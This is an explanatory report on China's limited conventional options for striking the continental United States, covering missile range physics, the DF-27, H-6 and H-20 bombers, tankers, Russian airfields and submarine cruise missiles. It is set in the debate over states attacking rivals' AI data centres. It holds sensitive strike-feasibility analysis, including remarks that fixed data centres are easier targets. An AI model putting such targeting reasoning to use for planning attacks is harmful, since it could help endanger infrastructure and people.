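# China's limited conventional options for striking the continental United States

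## What it takes to strike across the Pacific without nuclear weapons

The continental United States, meaning the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C., is nearly 7,000 km from China at the closest point. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have had nuclear missiles that can cross that distance since 1981, but until recently they had no known conventional (non-nuclear) weapon that could. The United States, by contrast, has long been able to hit targets deep inside China with conventional bombs and missiles.

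This imbalance has become relevant to AI because some strategists expect great powers to use force against each other's AI projects. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the argument that a state will attack a rival's AI project if it fears the rival will soon build artificial superintelligence. Such a system would be better than humans in every strategically important domain. The state would launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even bomb the computing and energy infrastructure that training depends on. Advocates of the argument call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction. The word "mutual" implies that both sides can do this damage, which raises the question of whether China could respond in kind if American conventional weapons hit a site in China during a conflict over AI.

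China would also have other ways to respond. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), judges that Chinese cyberattacks could at a minimum cause localised, temporary disruption to American infrastructure, such as stopping a gas pipeline for days to weeks. The PLA could also fire on American bases in Asia or threaten to use nuclear weapons. But operators can repair a pipeline's computers, an attack on bases in Japan would probably bring Japan into the war, and a nuclear threat would risk a nuclear response. A conventional strike on the American homeland would be the closest match to what China had suffered.

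In military strategy, a sanctuary is an area that an enemy cannot attack to useful effect because of distance, defences or political restraint. The continental United States was a sanctuary from China's conventional forces. The Marathon Initiative's *No Sanctuary* (2023) describes China's earlier options against the homeland as essentially cyberattack and strategic nuclear attack. The 2018 US National Defense Strategy had already called the homeland "no longer a sanctuary", but Sugden noted in *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021) that its public version described only non-kinetic attacks, meaning attacks without bombs or missiles. Sugden also found many studies of American conventional strikes on China and very few of the reverse.

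On 23 December 2025, the Pentagon published a list of China's conventional weapons that included the DF-27, a missile with a range of up to 8,000 km. Older works often say that every Chinese missile able to reach the continental United States is nuclear. That was a fair reading of the public evidence at the time, but it is now out of date.

### Why distance blunts conventional weapons

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts. To coast farther, it has to be moving faster when the engines stop. On the most economical path, and leaving out air resistance, the speed v it needs at that moment follows from

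v² = gR × 2s / (1 + s)

where g is gravity at the surface, R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and s is the sine of half the angle that the flight spans, measured at the Earth's centre. A range of 1,000 km takes about 3.0 km per second, 4,000 km takes 5.4, and 8,000 km takes 6.8.

The fuel a missile needs rises faster than its speed, because the missile must also lift the fuel it will burn later. The rocket equation puts the ratio of launch mass to the mass left at engine cut-off at e^(v/u), where v is the missile's speed at cut-off and u is the speed of the exhaust, roughly 2.6 km per second for a solid-fuel motor. Each kilogram left at cut-off therefore requires about 3 kg at launch for a range of 1,000 km, 8 kg for 4,000 km and 14 kg for 8,000 km. A real missile needs still more launch mass per kilogram of warhead, because gravity and drag slow it during the climb and part of the mass left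 at cut-off is empty motor casing. A missile of a given size must therefore carry a lighter warhead to fly farther.

Errors also grow with range. The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aimpoint within which half the warheads land. On the same economical path, a speed error of one metre per second at cut-off moves the point of impact by about 0.7 km on a 1,000 km flight, 2 km on a 4,000 km flight and more than 4 km on an 8,000 km flight. Good guidance keeps the speed error far below that. A warhead that steers during its descent can correct much of the remaining error, which is how conventional ballistic missiles became accurate enough to be useful. But steering gear adds mass, which a missile has less capacity to carry at longer range, and it has to keep working through a faster and hotter re-entry.

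A nuclear warhead makes up for both losses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) gives a yield of 425 kilotons for the warheads on most types of Chinese intercontinental missile. That is 850,000 times the energy of a conventional warhead with the force of half a tonne of TNT. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the energy, so the nuclear blast carries about 95 times as far. Relative to the size of the explosion, a nuclear warhead that misses by a kilometre is about as accurate as a conventional one that misses by ten metres. One nuclear missile can also replace a great many conventional ones, so the high cost of each long-range missile is a much bigger problem for a conventional attacker.

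Aircraft and cruise missiles (jet-powered missiles that fly within the atmosphere, usually low and below the speed of sound) can correct their course all the way to the target, so distance has little effect on their accuracy. Their range is limited by the fuel they can carry. A bomber's combat radius is the distance it can fly out with weapons and still return without refuelling, which is always less than half of what it could fly one way. Its operational reach is that radius plus the range of the missile it carries. Tanker aircraft can extend this reach if they can survive wherever the bomber needs to meet them. Hypersonic glide vehicles share features with both ballistic and cruise missiles. A rocket lifts the vehicle, which then glides and manoeuvres in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

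Beyond the flight itself, an attacker needs a working kill chain, the steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the result. The later steps get harder when the target is on another continent.

### Bases, bombers and tankers

The United States eases the problem of distance with air and naval bases in Japan, South Korea and Guam. Okinawa, the Japanese island with the largest concentration of American forces, is well under 1,000 km from the Chinese coast, and Guam is about 3,000 km away. The Department of Defense reports that Beijing grew more concerned in 2024 about American deployments of mid-range missile systems to the Philippines, which is closer to China than Guam is.

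The United States can also launch strikes from home. In 2025 the US Air Force had about 140 B-52, B-1B and stealthy B-2 bombers, and more than 400 tankers to refuel them and other aircraft. The US Navy had four Ohio-class submarines converted to carry up to 154 Tomahawk cruise missiles each, which have a range of roughly 1,600 km. Attack submarines and destroyers also carry Tomahawks, but fewer each.

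In June 2025 seven B-2s took off from Missouri, bombed nuclear sites in Iran and flew home, a round trip of about 37 hours with several refuellings. Beijing is slightly closer to Missouri than those sites are, so the raid shows that American bombers can cover the distance. It is poor evidence of how such an attack on China would go, because China's air defences are much stronger than Iran's were.

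China has nothing like this near North America. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), counts among America's advantages the "vast oceans" between it and other great powers and the absence of any competing power in its hemisphere. The PLA has few overseas footholds. Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026) lists a support base in Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa, and a joint logistics and training centre at the Ream naval base in Cambodia. The Pentagon also names 21 countries as possible future hosts. Of the six that Erickson mentions, Gabon and Equatorial Guinea are the closest to the United States, but they are nearly 9,000 km from Maine, farther than Seattle is from north-eastern China. Bombers would also need an airfield, which a port for resupplying warships does not provide.

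China also lacks the aircraft for such a strike. Its only bomber in service, the H-6, has a combat radius of about 3,500 km, according to the Department of Defense, and its longer-range successor, the H-20, has not yet entered service. China has dozens of tanker aircraft, while the United States has hundreds.

China has few conventional options for striking the continental United States largely because it built its forces to fight closer to home. The Pentagon's report says they currently focus on the First Island Chain, which runs from the Japanese archipelago to the Malay Peninsula, and aim to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. A country preparing for that war needs to hit airfields in Japan, ships at sea and the American base on Guam. It has little use for a conventional weapon that can reach Seattle, and for a long time China had no evident plan to buy one. Its priorities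 may be widening, as the same report forecasts that China's military will move towards being able to operate worldwide, and says the navy aims to build six more aircraft carriers by 2035, for a total of nine.

### What the Pentagon says China has fielded

The "Fielded Conventional Strike" table in the appendix to the Department of Defense's report is the most authoritative public list of the ranges of China's non-nuclear weapons. The report's 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026.

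| Weapon | Kind | Range (km) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-11A, DF-15, DF-16 | Short-range ballistic missiles | 300–1,000 | Land targets |
| DF-17, DF-21 | Medium-range ballistic missiles | 1,500–2,000 | Land targets and ships |
| CJ-10, CJ-100 | Ground-launched cruise missiles | 1,500–2,000 | Land targets and ships |
| DF-26 | Intermediate-range ballistic missile | 3,000–4,000 | Land targets and ships |
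| DF-27 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | 5,000–8,000 | Land targets and ships |
| J-16 fighter with PL-17 missile | Air-to-air missile | 1,400 | Aircraft |
| H-6 bomber with YJ-12 or YJ-83 | Air-launched cruise missiles | 3,100–4,000 | Ships |
| H-6 bomber with YJ-21 or CJ-20 | Air-launched ballistic and cruise missiles | 4,000–5,500 | Land targets |

The DF-27 counts as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) because the upper part of its range band exceeds about 5,500 km, the customary threshold. The aircraft figures are for operational reach, which already includes the combat radius. According to a note, actual reach varies with mission, payload and refuelling. The numbers are rough. For example, the lower figure for the H-6 against ships, 3,100 km, is less than the combat radius the note gives for the bomber alone.

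The list is also incomplete. It includes no weapons launched from submarines or surface ships. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the new format focuses on new information and leaves out older assessments that the Pentagon still holds, so a weapon's absence is weak evidence that China lacks it. Korda adds that the report came too early to cover the September 2025 military parade, where China showed several new systems. Many of the Pentagon report's data points, as Erickson notes, stop in late 2024 or early 2025, so they were nearly two years old by the end of 2026.

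Subject to those cautions, every weapon in the table except the DF-27 has a range of 5,500 km or less. Together, these weapons cover Taiwan, Japan, the Philippines and Guam, but not the continental United States.

### From north-eastern China to Seattle

Ranges mean little without distances to set them against. The shortest route between two points on the Earth's surface is an arc of a great circle, a circle whose centre is also the centre of the Earth. Its length is

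d = R × arccos(sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the two points, Δλ is the difference between their longitudes and R is again 6,371 km.

China's far north-eastern corner, on the Russian border, and Seattle both lie at about 48 degrees north, which simplifies the calculation. They are 102.6 degrees of longitude apart. The sine of 48 degrees, squared, is 0.552, the cosine squared is 0.448, and the cosine of 102.6 degrees is −0.218. The cosine of the angle between the two places is therefore 0.552 − 0.098, or about 0.454. That angle is 63 degrees, or about 7,000 km along a great circle.

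The shortest route, a great circle, curves north over Russia's Kamchatka peninsula, the Bering Sea and south-western Alaska. It is about 600 km shorter than flying due east along the 48th parallel, which looks like the direct route on a flat map.

The 7,000 km to Seattle is 1,500 km more than the H-6's longest reach in the table. It falls in the upper half of the DF-27's estimated range, so whether the missile can reach Seattle depends on which end of the Pentagon's estimate is right. Erickson reads the report as putting the north-western part of the continental United States within range. Washington, D.C., about 9,800 km from the same corner, is out of range of both even at the highest estimates. Anchorage is only about 4,700 km away, which is one reason to distinguish Alaska from the 48 contiguous states when discussing threats to "the homeland".

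The choice of starting point also overstates China's reach. Few places in the country are closer to Seattle than that corner, and a launcher there would be right next to a foreign border. From the Bohai Sea, the gulf east of Beijing, the distance is about 8,500 km. On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile that came down more than 7,200 km away. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) believe it was a JL-2, an older nuclear missile. They conclude that from waters near China it could reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States, even though the distance it flew looks like enough to reach Seattle on a map.

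The PLA may be unable to strike effectively at the far end of its missiles' range. The Department of Defense thinks that in an operation against foreign intervention, PLA strikes "would probably be effective within 1,500-2,000 nautical miles" of the mainland (2,800 to 3,700 km), less than half the DF-27's maximum range. The Department attributes this limit to the PLA's surveillance, communication and command networks, which have to find a target and pass its position to a launcher quickly enough. But the estimate concerns forces on their way to a war, including many moving ships and aircraft. A data centre stays in one place and appears on commercial satellite images, so the first steps of the kill chain are much easier against it than against an aircraft carrier. The limit therefore can't simply be applied to fixed sites in America. The Department also expects Chinese strikes to pose a serious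 challenge only "in sufficient volume". That condition does apply to fixed sites, and a handful of very long-range missiles would not meet it.

### The nuclear missiles that already reach

None of these limits protects the United States from China's nuclear forces. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles with ranges from 11,200 to 13,000 km, and 409 warheads assigned to them. Together, these missiles can reach all of the continental United States. Only the far south-east is near the range limit of some of them, because southern Florida is more than 12,000 km from the silo field at Hami, in north-west China.

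China has shown that at least one of these missiles works at close to full range. In September 2024 the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, fired an unarmed DF-31B from Hainan into the Pacific near French Polynesia, about 11,000 km away. It was China's first ICBM launch into the Pacific since 1980. Between those launches, according to the Department of Defense, China tested its ICBMs almost exclusively inside its own borders, where there is no room for a full-range flight. The newer JL-3, a submarine-launched missile, can reach most of the continental United States, according to Erickson.

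American officials often describe the missile threat without separating nuclear from conventional warheads. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told the House intelligence committee in March that Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan were developing missiles "with nuclear and conventional payloads" that put the homeland in range, and that the total threat would pass 16,000 missiles by 2035. That figure combines all five countries and both kinds of payload, so it does not show how many conventional missiles China alone might have.

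A defender watching a missile climb has little time to work out whether it is nuclear or conventional, a problem analysts call warhead ambiguity. The Pentagon includes China's DF-26 in its table of conventional weapons, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also lists it among China's nuclear forces and assumes that roughly a third of the missile's 300 launchers have a nuclear mission. The DF-27 appears only in the Pentagon's table. That fits the Pentagon's description of it as a conventional weapon, but a radar operator in Alaska who saw one coming could not confirm that before it landed.

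## Bombers: the H-6 and the H-20

China's only bomber in service, the H-6, is a modernised version of the Soviet Tu-16, a design from the early 1950s. Chinese factories still build it, and by late 2020 the PLA had as many as 231. The H-6K, in service since 2009, is the main version for conventional attacks on land targets and can carry six cruise missiles under its wings. The H-6J attacks ships. The H-6N, which China first showed in public in 2019, can carry one large ballistic missile under its fuselage. About 20 H-6Ns have a nuclear role.

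An H-6K can launch missiles from a distance and turn for home without flying over its target. It can strike land targets up to 5,500 km away. About 3,500 km of that is the bomber's combat radius, which leaves 2,000 km for the missile. The Pentagon's table also gives 2,000 km as the upper figure for the range of the CJ-10, the ground-launched relative of the H-6's CJ-20 cruise missile.

Even from China's far north-eastern corner, an H-6 strike would fall 1,500 km short of Seattle, the nearest large city in the contiguous states, 7,000 km away. Extending the missile's range would close the gap more efficiently than extending the bomber's combat radius, because each extra kilometre of radius requires two more kilometres of flying, one out and one back. To hit Seattle from there, an H-6 would need either enough fuel to fly another 3,000 km or a missile with a range of 3,500 km. The Pentagon's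 table lists no air-launched missile with anything like that range.

The gap is wider in practice because China bases its bombers in the centre and east of the country, not in the far north-east. The closest of their home airfields is about 9,200 km from Seattle, and even Anchorage is roughly 7,000 km from those airfields. The bombers could reach Alaska only if they first moved north. From an airfield in the far north-east, Anchorage is well within the H-6's maximum reach. The westernmost Aleutian Islands are only about 2,700 km away, so an H-6 could fly over them and return.

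Combat radius includes the return flight, so a bomber with a combat radius of 3,500 km can fly at least 7,000 km one way. Distance alone therefore does not rule out a one-way raid on Seattle. In April 1942, 16 American bombers took off from an aircraft carrier, bombed Japan and flew on towards China because they could not land on the ship again. The raid lifted American morale but did little damage, and all 16 aircraft were lost. A similar Chinese raid would sacrifice one bomber for every six cruise missiles, during a war in which the PLA would want those bombers near Taiwan. The H-6 is also large, subsonic and easy to detect on radar. It would have to fly for about six hours before launching its missiles, much of that time within reach of American fighters in Alaska.

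### Refuelling in the air

Tankers could in principle supply the missing fuel, but few H-6s can use them. The H-6N has the refuelling probe that the H-6K lacks, and it is also the variant with the nuclear mission. If China sent H-6Ns towards North America on a conventional raid, it would risk part of its small nuclear force, and American commanders would have good reason to suspect a nuclear attack.

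The H-6N may also have conventional uses. In August 2026 a Chinese military documentary showed one carrying a single large missile under its fuselage. Liang (2026), in *PLA documentary debuts H-6N bomber carrying single large missile*, quotes an expert who thinks the weapon could be a ballistic missile for striking ships or land targets. The range of a conventional version is not public. The Pentagon calls the H-6N's ballistic missile a "theater" weapon, meaning one for use within a region.

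China's main modern tanker is the YU-20, a version of its Y-20 transport aircraft. China Military's *Official PLA Y-20 promo video debuts rare footage of H-6N aerial refueling* (2026) describes a June 2026 video as the first of its kind to show a YU-20 refuelling an H-6N. China has probably practised this for years, since the China Aviation Museum attributes the crash of an H-6N in September 2021 to a loss of control during refuelling. In the most recent joint patrol with Russia, also in June 2026, the YU-20 was there instead to extend the range of the fighter escorts, according to an expert quoted in China Military's *China, Russia conduct 11th joint strategic air patrol* (2026). The Aviationist (2026), a military aviation news site, describes Chinese footage of the YU-20 refuelling two J-16 fighters at once.

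H-6Ns would need aerial refuelling to raid Seattle. From China's north-eastern corner, each would have to fly about 10,000 km in all, some 3,000 km beyond its range without refuelling. From the nearest H-6 home base, the round trip would be about 14,400 km, more than double that range. The tankers would also burn fuel flying to the meeting point. China has only dozens of tankers, and in a war over Taiwan its fighters and radar aircraft would need them too.

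A bomber gains little range from refuelling soon after take-off, when its tanks are still nearly full. For a large gain, the tanker has to meet it far along the route, over the Russian Far East or the northern Pacific. A YU-20 is as big as an airliner, has no stealth and cannot defend itself. The Pentagon's table gives the PLA's PL-17 air-to-air missile a special role against "HVAA", the military abbreviation for high-value aircraft such as tankers and flying radar stations, so the PLA clearly understands how much depends on tankers. China's own tankers would be equally attractive targets for American fighters.

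### Russian airfields and the flight near Alaska

Russia could put Seattle within the H-6K's reach without tankers by letting the bomber take off from Chukotka, its north-easternmost region, which is about 4,000 km from the city. From there, an H-6K could fly 2,000 km, launch its cruise missiles and return with fuel to spare.

This possibility drew attention on 24 July 2024, when two Chinese H-6s and two Russian Tu-95 bombers flew together near Alaska. The fullest account is *Why Did China and Russia Stage a Joint Bomber Exercise near Alaska*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The exercise was the two countries' eighth joint bomber flight since 2019, but the first near Alaska and the first in which both countries' bombers took off from the same Russian base. The bombers, escorted by Russian fighters, came within 200 miles (about 320 km) of the Alaskan coast. They stayed in international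 airspace but crossed Alaska's air defence identification zone, a belt of airspace in which the United States asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. *Russian & Chinese Incursions into Alaska ADIZ/EEZ (2019-Present)*, from Senator Sullivan's office, calls the flight an "incursion", which could wrongly suggest that the bombers entered American airspace.

General Gregory Guillot had already predicted in March that Chinese aircraft might appear in the zone "as early as this year", according to FDD (2024), a policy brief from another Washington think tank. Guillot heads NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace. NORAD told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it did not see the flight as a threat.

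The flight did show that H-6s can operate near North America from a Russian airfield, and that Moscow was willing to let them do so in peacetime. An earlier step came in 2022, when Russian and Chinese bombers landed at each other's bases after a patrol near Japan, according to TWZ's *Chinese H-6 Missile Carrier Jets Appear For The First Time Off Alaska*.

The patrol is much weaker evidence that China could attack the contiguous states. Alaska's Bering Sea coast is some 3,000 km from Seattle, farther than the H-6's cruise missiles can fly. To get within range, the bombers would have had to fly about another thousand kilometres, past Alaska's defences. A real attack would also require Russia to host Chinese missiles, fuel and ground crews, and the United States would have a good chance of spotting their arrival by satellite. Above all, Moscow would have to accept that the United States might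 treat it as a party to the war and bomb the airfield. Permission for a patrol is little evidence of whether Russia would take that risk for China. The Pentagon thinks joint exercises may bring "modest advancements" in what the two militaries can do together in peacetime.

The three joint patrols since then have stayed in the western Pacific. In the latest, on 27 June 2026, H-6s and Tu-95s flew over the Sea of Japan, the East China Sea and the Pacific, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Chinese and Russian aircraft activity around Japan* (2026). The Russian defence ministry said the patrol lasted six hours.

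General Stephen Davis leads Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates America's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. His written testimony to the Senate in April 2026, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis 2026), dates the first joint patrol off Alaska to "last year". The testimony almost certainly misdates the July 2024 flight rather than describing a second one.

### The H-20's missed debuts

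The H-6's limits would matter less if China had a modern long-range bomber, which it has been promising for a decade. In September 2016 General Ma Xiaotian, then the air force commander, said publicly that China was developing one. Outside analysts expect the aircraft, the H-20, to be a subsonic stealth flying wing, roughly like the American B-2.

Since then, Chinese officials and state media have repeatedly raised expectations. A military spokesperson reported "great progress" in 2018. In early 2021, an air force recruitment video ended with a glimpse of a flying wing. State media suggested in July 2022 that a first flight was close, and in March 2024 the air force's deputy commander said the public would see the bomber "very soon". In January 2025, pictures on Chinese social media appeared to show a test flight, but no official confirmed it. The National Security Journal, a commentary site,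 points out that China has never set an official date for a first flight or for entry into service.

American forecasts have moved the other way. The Pentagon's 2024 report said the H-20 "may debut sometime in the next decade". EurAsian Times' *China's H-20 Stealth Bomber Not To Debut Until 2030, Pentagon Says* notes that this could mean either a public unveiling or entry into service, which could be years apart. TWZ's *China "Just Not There Yet" On H-20 Stealth Bomber* observes that the 2025 report does not mention the H-20. Since that edition left out older assessments, the omission does not mean that the Pentagon thinks China has cancelled the project.

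Officials have been blunter in interviews. In 2024 an unnamed American intelligence official called the H-20 "not really" a concern and said its designers had run into many engineering problems. The official expected it to be far less stealthy than American aircraft. In early 2026 Davis told TWZ that the Chinese were "just not there yet" and described China as "a regional bomber force at best". This dismissal is somewhat credible because generals asking Congress to pay for a new bomber usually have more to gain from playing up a rival's, though Davis also has some reason to praise American bombers at China's expense.

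By early December 2026 the H-20 had still not made a public first flight or been unveiled. China's largest air show was due to open in Zhuhai on 7 December, and the air force planned to show 33 types of equipment there. *China's J-20A stealth fighter to make first airshow performance* (Li, 2026) lists three fighters, a transport aircraft and a tanker for the flying displays, but no bomber.

The H-20's absence is more striking because so many other Chinese aircraft have appeared in the meantime. TWZ lists two new stealth fighters, a radar aircraft and two very large flying-wing drones, and adds that official hints about the H-20 have largely stopped. China's aircraft industry can clearly produce new designs quickly. Either the H-20 is unusually difficult or the PLA has given other aircraft priority, but the public evidence does not show which.

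### How far an H-20 might fly

All figures for the H-20 are estimates, since nobody outside China has reliably seen the aircraft. In 2021 the Department of Defense projected a range of at least 8,500 km and a payload of at least 10 tonnes. According to TWZ, the American military has also estimated its maximum unrefuelled range at close to 10,000 km.

A bomber's combat radius is at most half its range, which press reports sometimes overlook when they compare such figures with the distance to the United States and conclude that the H-20 could strike it. The table below uses combat radius and adds a cruise missile with a range of 2,000 km. It leaves out refuelling, and the H-20 rows overstate the bomber's reach because they allow nothing for reserve fuel.

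| Bomber | Combat radius (km) | Reach with missile (km) | Shortfall to Seattle from the north-eastern corner (km) | Shortfall to Seattle from the nearest H-6 home base (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-6K or H-6N | 3,500 | 5,500 | 1,500 | 3,700 |
| H-20, if its range is 8,500 km | 4,250 | 6,250 | 750 | 2,950 |
| H-20, if its range is 10,000 km | 5,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 2,200 |

Even on the higher estimate, an H-20 could only just reach Seattle, and only from an airfield beside the Russian border. From the bases that China's bombers use now, it would need tankers. Stealth would help the bomber get past radars, but the tankers are not stealthy, and an enemy who spotted a YU-20 alone over the northern Pacific would probably guess that it was there to refuel a bomber. A missile with a longer range than the CJ-20 would extend the H-20's reach considerably, and China might well build one for a new bomber.

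### From a first flight to a usable force

The H-20's first flight would not give China a new way to strike the United States for years. The American B-21, a stealth bomber now in testing, shows how long this can take. It was unveiled in December 2022 and first flew in November 2023. A second aircraft joined the flight tests only in September 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force's *US Air Force announces arrival of second B-21 test aircraft*. Defence Blog's *Operational pilot flies B-21 Raider in historic first for U.S. testing* reports that in June 2026 the programme was moving into tests that combine engineering work with trials by the crews who will use the aircraft. That was two and a half years after the first flight, in a country that already had decades of experience with stealth bombers. The older B-2 first flew in 1989 and reached an operational base at the end of 1993.

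The Pentagon expects a similar or longer wait for other new Chinese aircraft. Two Chinese companies flew prototypes of sixth-generation combat aircraft in December 2024, and the Pentagon expects such aircraft to be operational by 2035. If the H-20 flew in 2027 and then progressed as quickly as the B-2 did, it would reach its first squadron in about 2031.

China would then need enough stealth bombers, since some of any fleet is always in maintenance or training. The United States sent seven of its roughly 20 B-2s against Iran. China may be able to build bombers faster than the United States did. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) describes China's fleet of J-20 stealth fighters as growing at an impressive pace. But if China builds bombers quickly before testing is complete, every flaw found late means refitting all the aircraft already built, as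 Defence Blog notes of the B-21. Stealth bombers also need their own hangars and maintenance crews, and the US Air Force had to begin large construction projects at three bases before the B-21 could arrive.

Training crews may take the longest. The B-2 raid on Iran took about 37 hours, whereas the joint patrol in June 2026 lasted six. For long missions, crews need practice at meeting tankers in the dark and in bad weather, staying alert for more than a day, and changing plans far from home. American crews get that practice constantly. Davis told the Senate that the command had carried out more overseas bomber missions in the past year than in the previous decade. Chinese crews could gain the same experience, but they would have to fly far beyond the First Island Chain, and other countries would probably notice.

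### A bomber for the Pacific

Analysts disagree about how much the H-20 will matter. Weichert, writing for the defence site 19FortyFive in reply to Davis, argues that its debut will end American air dominance in the Second Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Guam towards New Guinea. Weichert thinks China would use the bomber against hubs such as Guam and build enough of them to overwhelm the smaller but more advanced American fleet. According to TWZ, a bomber like the H-20 could threaten parts of the continental United States, as well as Guam and Hawaii.

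Davis's testimony presents the H-20 as part of a regional problem, grouping it with new naval weapons that would keep American and allied forces at a distance "in a regional conflict". An earlier statement by Bussiere, Davis's predecessor, uses nearly the same words.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Weichert's argument is about Guam, and it could be right even if the H-20 never flew near Seattle. H-6s can already hit Guam with cruise missiles, but an H-20 could carry more weapons there, approach from the east, where defenders might be less prepared, and better survive modern fighters. Those are good reasons to build a bomber with a range of 8,500 km or more, so the range alone does not show that China wants to bomb the American mainland.

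An H-20 could later threaten the continental United States even if it was designed to strike Guam. The clearest warnings would be China buying many more tankers, routinely refuelling its bombers over the open Pacific, or developing a conventional air-launched missile with a range well above 2,000 km. Any of these would greatly weaken the case that the H-20 is only a regional bomber.

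## Cruise missiles launched from submarines and ships

A submarine can make up for a missile's short range by carrying it closer to the target. China's ground-launched cruise missiles, the CJ-10 and CJ-100, fly 1,500 to 2,000 km, less than a third of the distance from China to Seattle. A missile with the same range launched from a submarine 500 km off Oregon could hit targets deep in the American West.

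The Soviet Union faced a similar range problem. From the late 1960s, it sent Yankee-class submarines to patrol off the American coasts because their nuclear missiles could fly only about 2,400 km. The US Navy followed many of them with the help of listening devices on the seabed. Once the Soviets had longer-range missiles, they kept most of their newer submarines near home, where their fleet could protect them.

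Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, who heads the US Office of Naval Intelligence, told a congressional commission that China's nuclear-armed submarines can now hit parts of the United States with the JL-3 missile from inside the First Island Chain (Brookes, 2026, *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes*). They can therefore avoid a dangerous voyage past American sensors. A submarine carrying cruise missiles would still have to make that voyage, because cruise missiles have a much shorter range than the JL-3.

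The submarine-launched missile that China tested in July 2026 also belongs to the nuclear force, although it carried a dummy warhead. The state news agency Xinhua called it a "submarine-launched strategic missile", and "strategic" here means nuclear. The test is therefore not evidence that China can hit America with conventional missiles from the sea. *China reveals advanced nuclear sub was used to test-fire missile* (2026) takes Xinhua's statement to mean that one of China's newest submarines fired the missile, but Xinhua said only that China's nuclear submarines have reached their third generation and that they carried out the launch, without identifying the submarine.

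Russia already has that ability. Guillot told the Senate in March 2026 (*Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*) that Russia had sent Severodvinsk-class submarines on long deployments in both the Atlantic and the Pacific during 2025. Russian doctrine provides for using conventional cruise missiles against critical infrastructure in North America. Guillot said China's leaders will have the option of striking with conventional sea-launched cruise missiles "in the coming years".

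### Which missiles China has at sea

Popular accounts sometimes say that Chinese submarines and destroyers carry the CJ-10. The Department of Defense lists the CJ-10 and CJ-100 only as ground-launched, but its table omits naval weapons.

The YJ-18C, which China showed at its military parade in September 2025, is the best candidate for a land-attack missile at sea. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that cruise missiles from the navy, air force and Rocket Force (the CJ-20A, YJ-18C and CJ-1000) appeared together for the first time. The CJ-20A is launched from aircraft and the CJ-1000 is carried by truck, so the YJ-18C must be the navy's missile, and China Daily calls it "ship-launched". The state newspaper Global Times (2025) describes all three as long-range weapons for precise strikes on high-value military targets.

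China has not published the YJ-18C's range. American officials have estimated the range of the original YJ-18, an anti-ship missile, at about 540 km. Naval News' *Major Upgrade Sees Hypersonic Ship-Killer Missiles Aboard China's AIP Submarines* describes the YJ-18 as essentially a Russian Kalibr missile with a supersonic final stage. The Kalibr family also includes a subsonic land-attack version that flies several times as far as the anti-ship one, partly because it carries more fuel in place of the extra stage. China could have extended the YJ-18C's range in the same way, but that is a guess based on the YJ-18's similarity to the Kalibr. The YJ-18C has been shown on a parade truck but might not yet be in service on submarines.

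The parade also included four new hypersonic missiles, the YJ-15, YJ-17, YJ-19 and YJ-20. According to China Daily, the PLA says aircraft, ships and submarines can use them against both ships and land targets. Naval News sees the YJ-19 as the YJ-18's replacement on submarines. But these are mainly anti-ship missiles, and unless they fly much farther than the YJ-18, they would threaten only land near the coast.

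American statements about land-attack missiles on Chinese submarines have grown firmer. Official wording from before the Type 093B guided-missile submarine appeared, reposted by IMR Media, was that the boat could offer a clandestine land-attack option "if equipped" with suitable missiles. In October 2023 the Pentagon predicted that the Chinese navy would be able to strike land targets from submarines and surface ships "in the short term", according to Dawn's *US sees threat to aircraft carriers as China launches guided missile subs*. At a March 2026 hearing, Brookes described the Type 093B's launch cells as capable of firing both anti-ship and land-attack cruise missiles. At the same hearing Seif (2026), who commands the US Navy's submarine forces, said in *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific* that these boats and their successors could launch "a significant salvo"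 of long-range land-attack missiles while submerged.

Neither admiral named the missile. According to a report covered by Breaking Defense, the cells are likely to hold anti-ship weapons such as the YJ-19 instead. Both views can be true, because a cell that fits a land-attack missile may only ever carry anti-ship missiles. As of December 2026, no specific type of land-attack missile is publicly known to be aboard a Chinese submarine. It would be rash to assume that the submarines carry none, given what two admirals with access to secret intelligence told Congress's commission.

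### The Type 093B and its successors

The Type 093B, which the US Navy calls the Shang III, is a nuclear-powered attack submarine with 24 vertical launch cells. China also has more than 50 diesel-electric submarines, but they are much less suited to crossing the Pacific because they must come near the surface to run their diesel engines and recharge their batteries.

According to Brookes, China launched at least six of an expected eight Type 093Bs between 2022 and March 2026. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, also counts at least six hulls, KEYT reports. After launch, a submarine still has to be fitted out and complete sea trials. Brookes counted "at least two" guided-missile submarines in the operating fleet and expected up to six more by 2027.

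Six boats with 24 cells each have 144 cells, slightly fewer than the number of Tomahawks that one converted American Ohio-class submarine can carry. All eight Type 093Bs together would have 192 cells, but their crews would probably want to fill many of those with anti-ship missiles.

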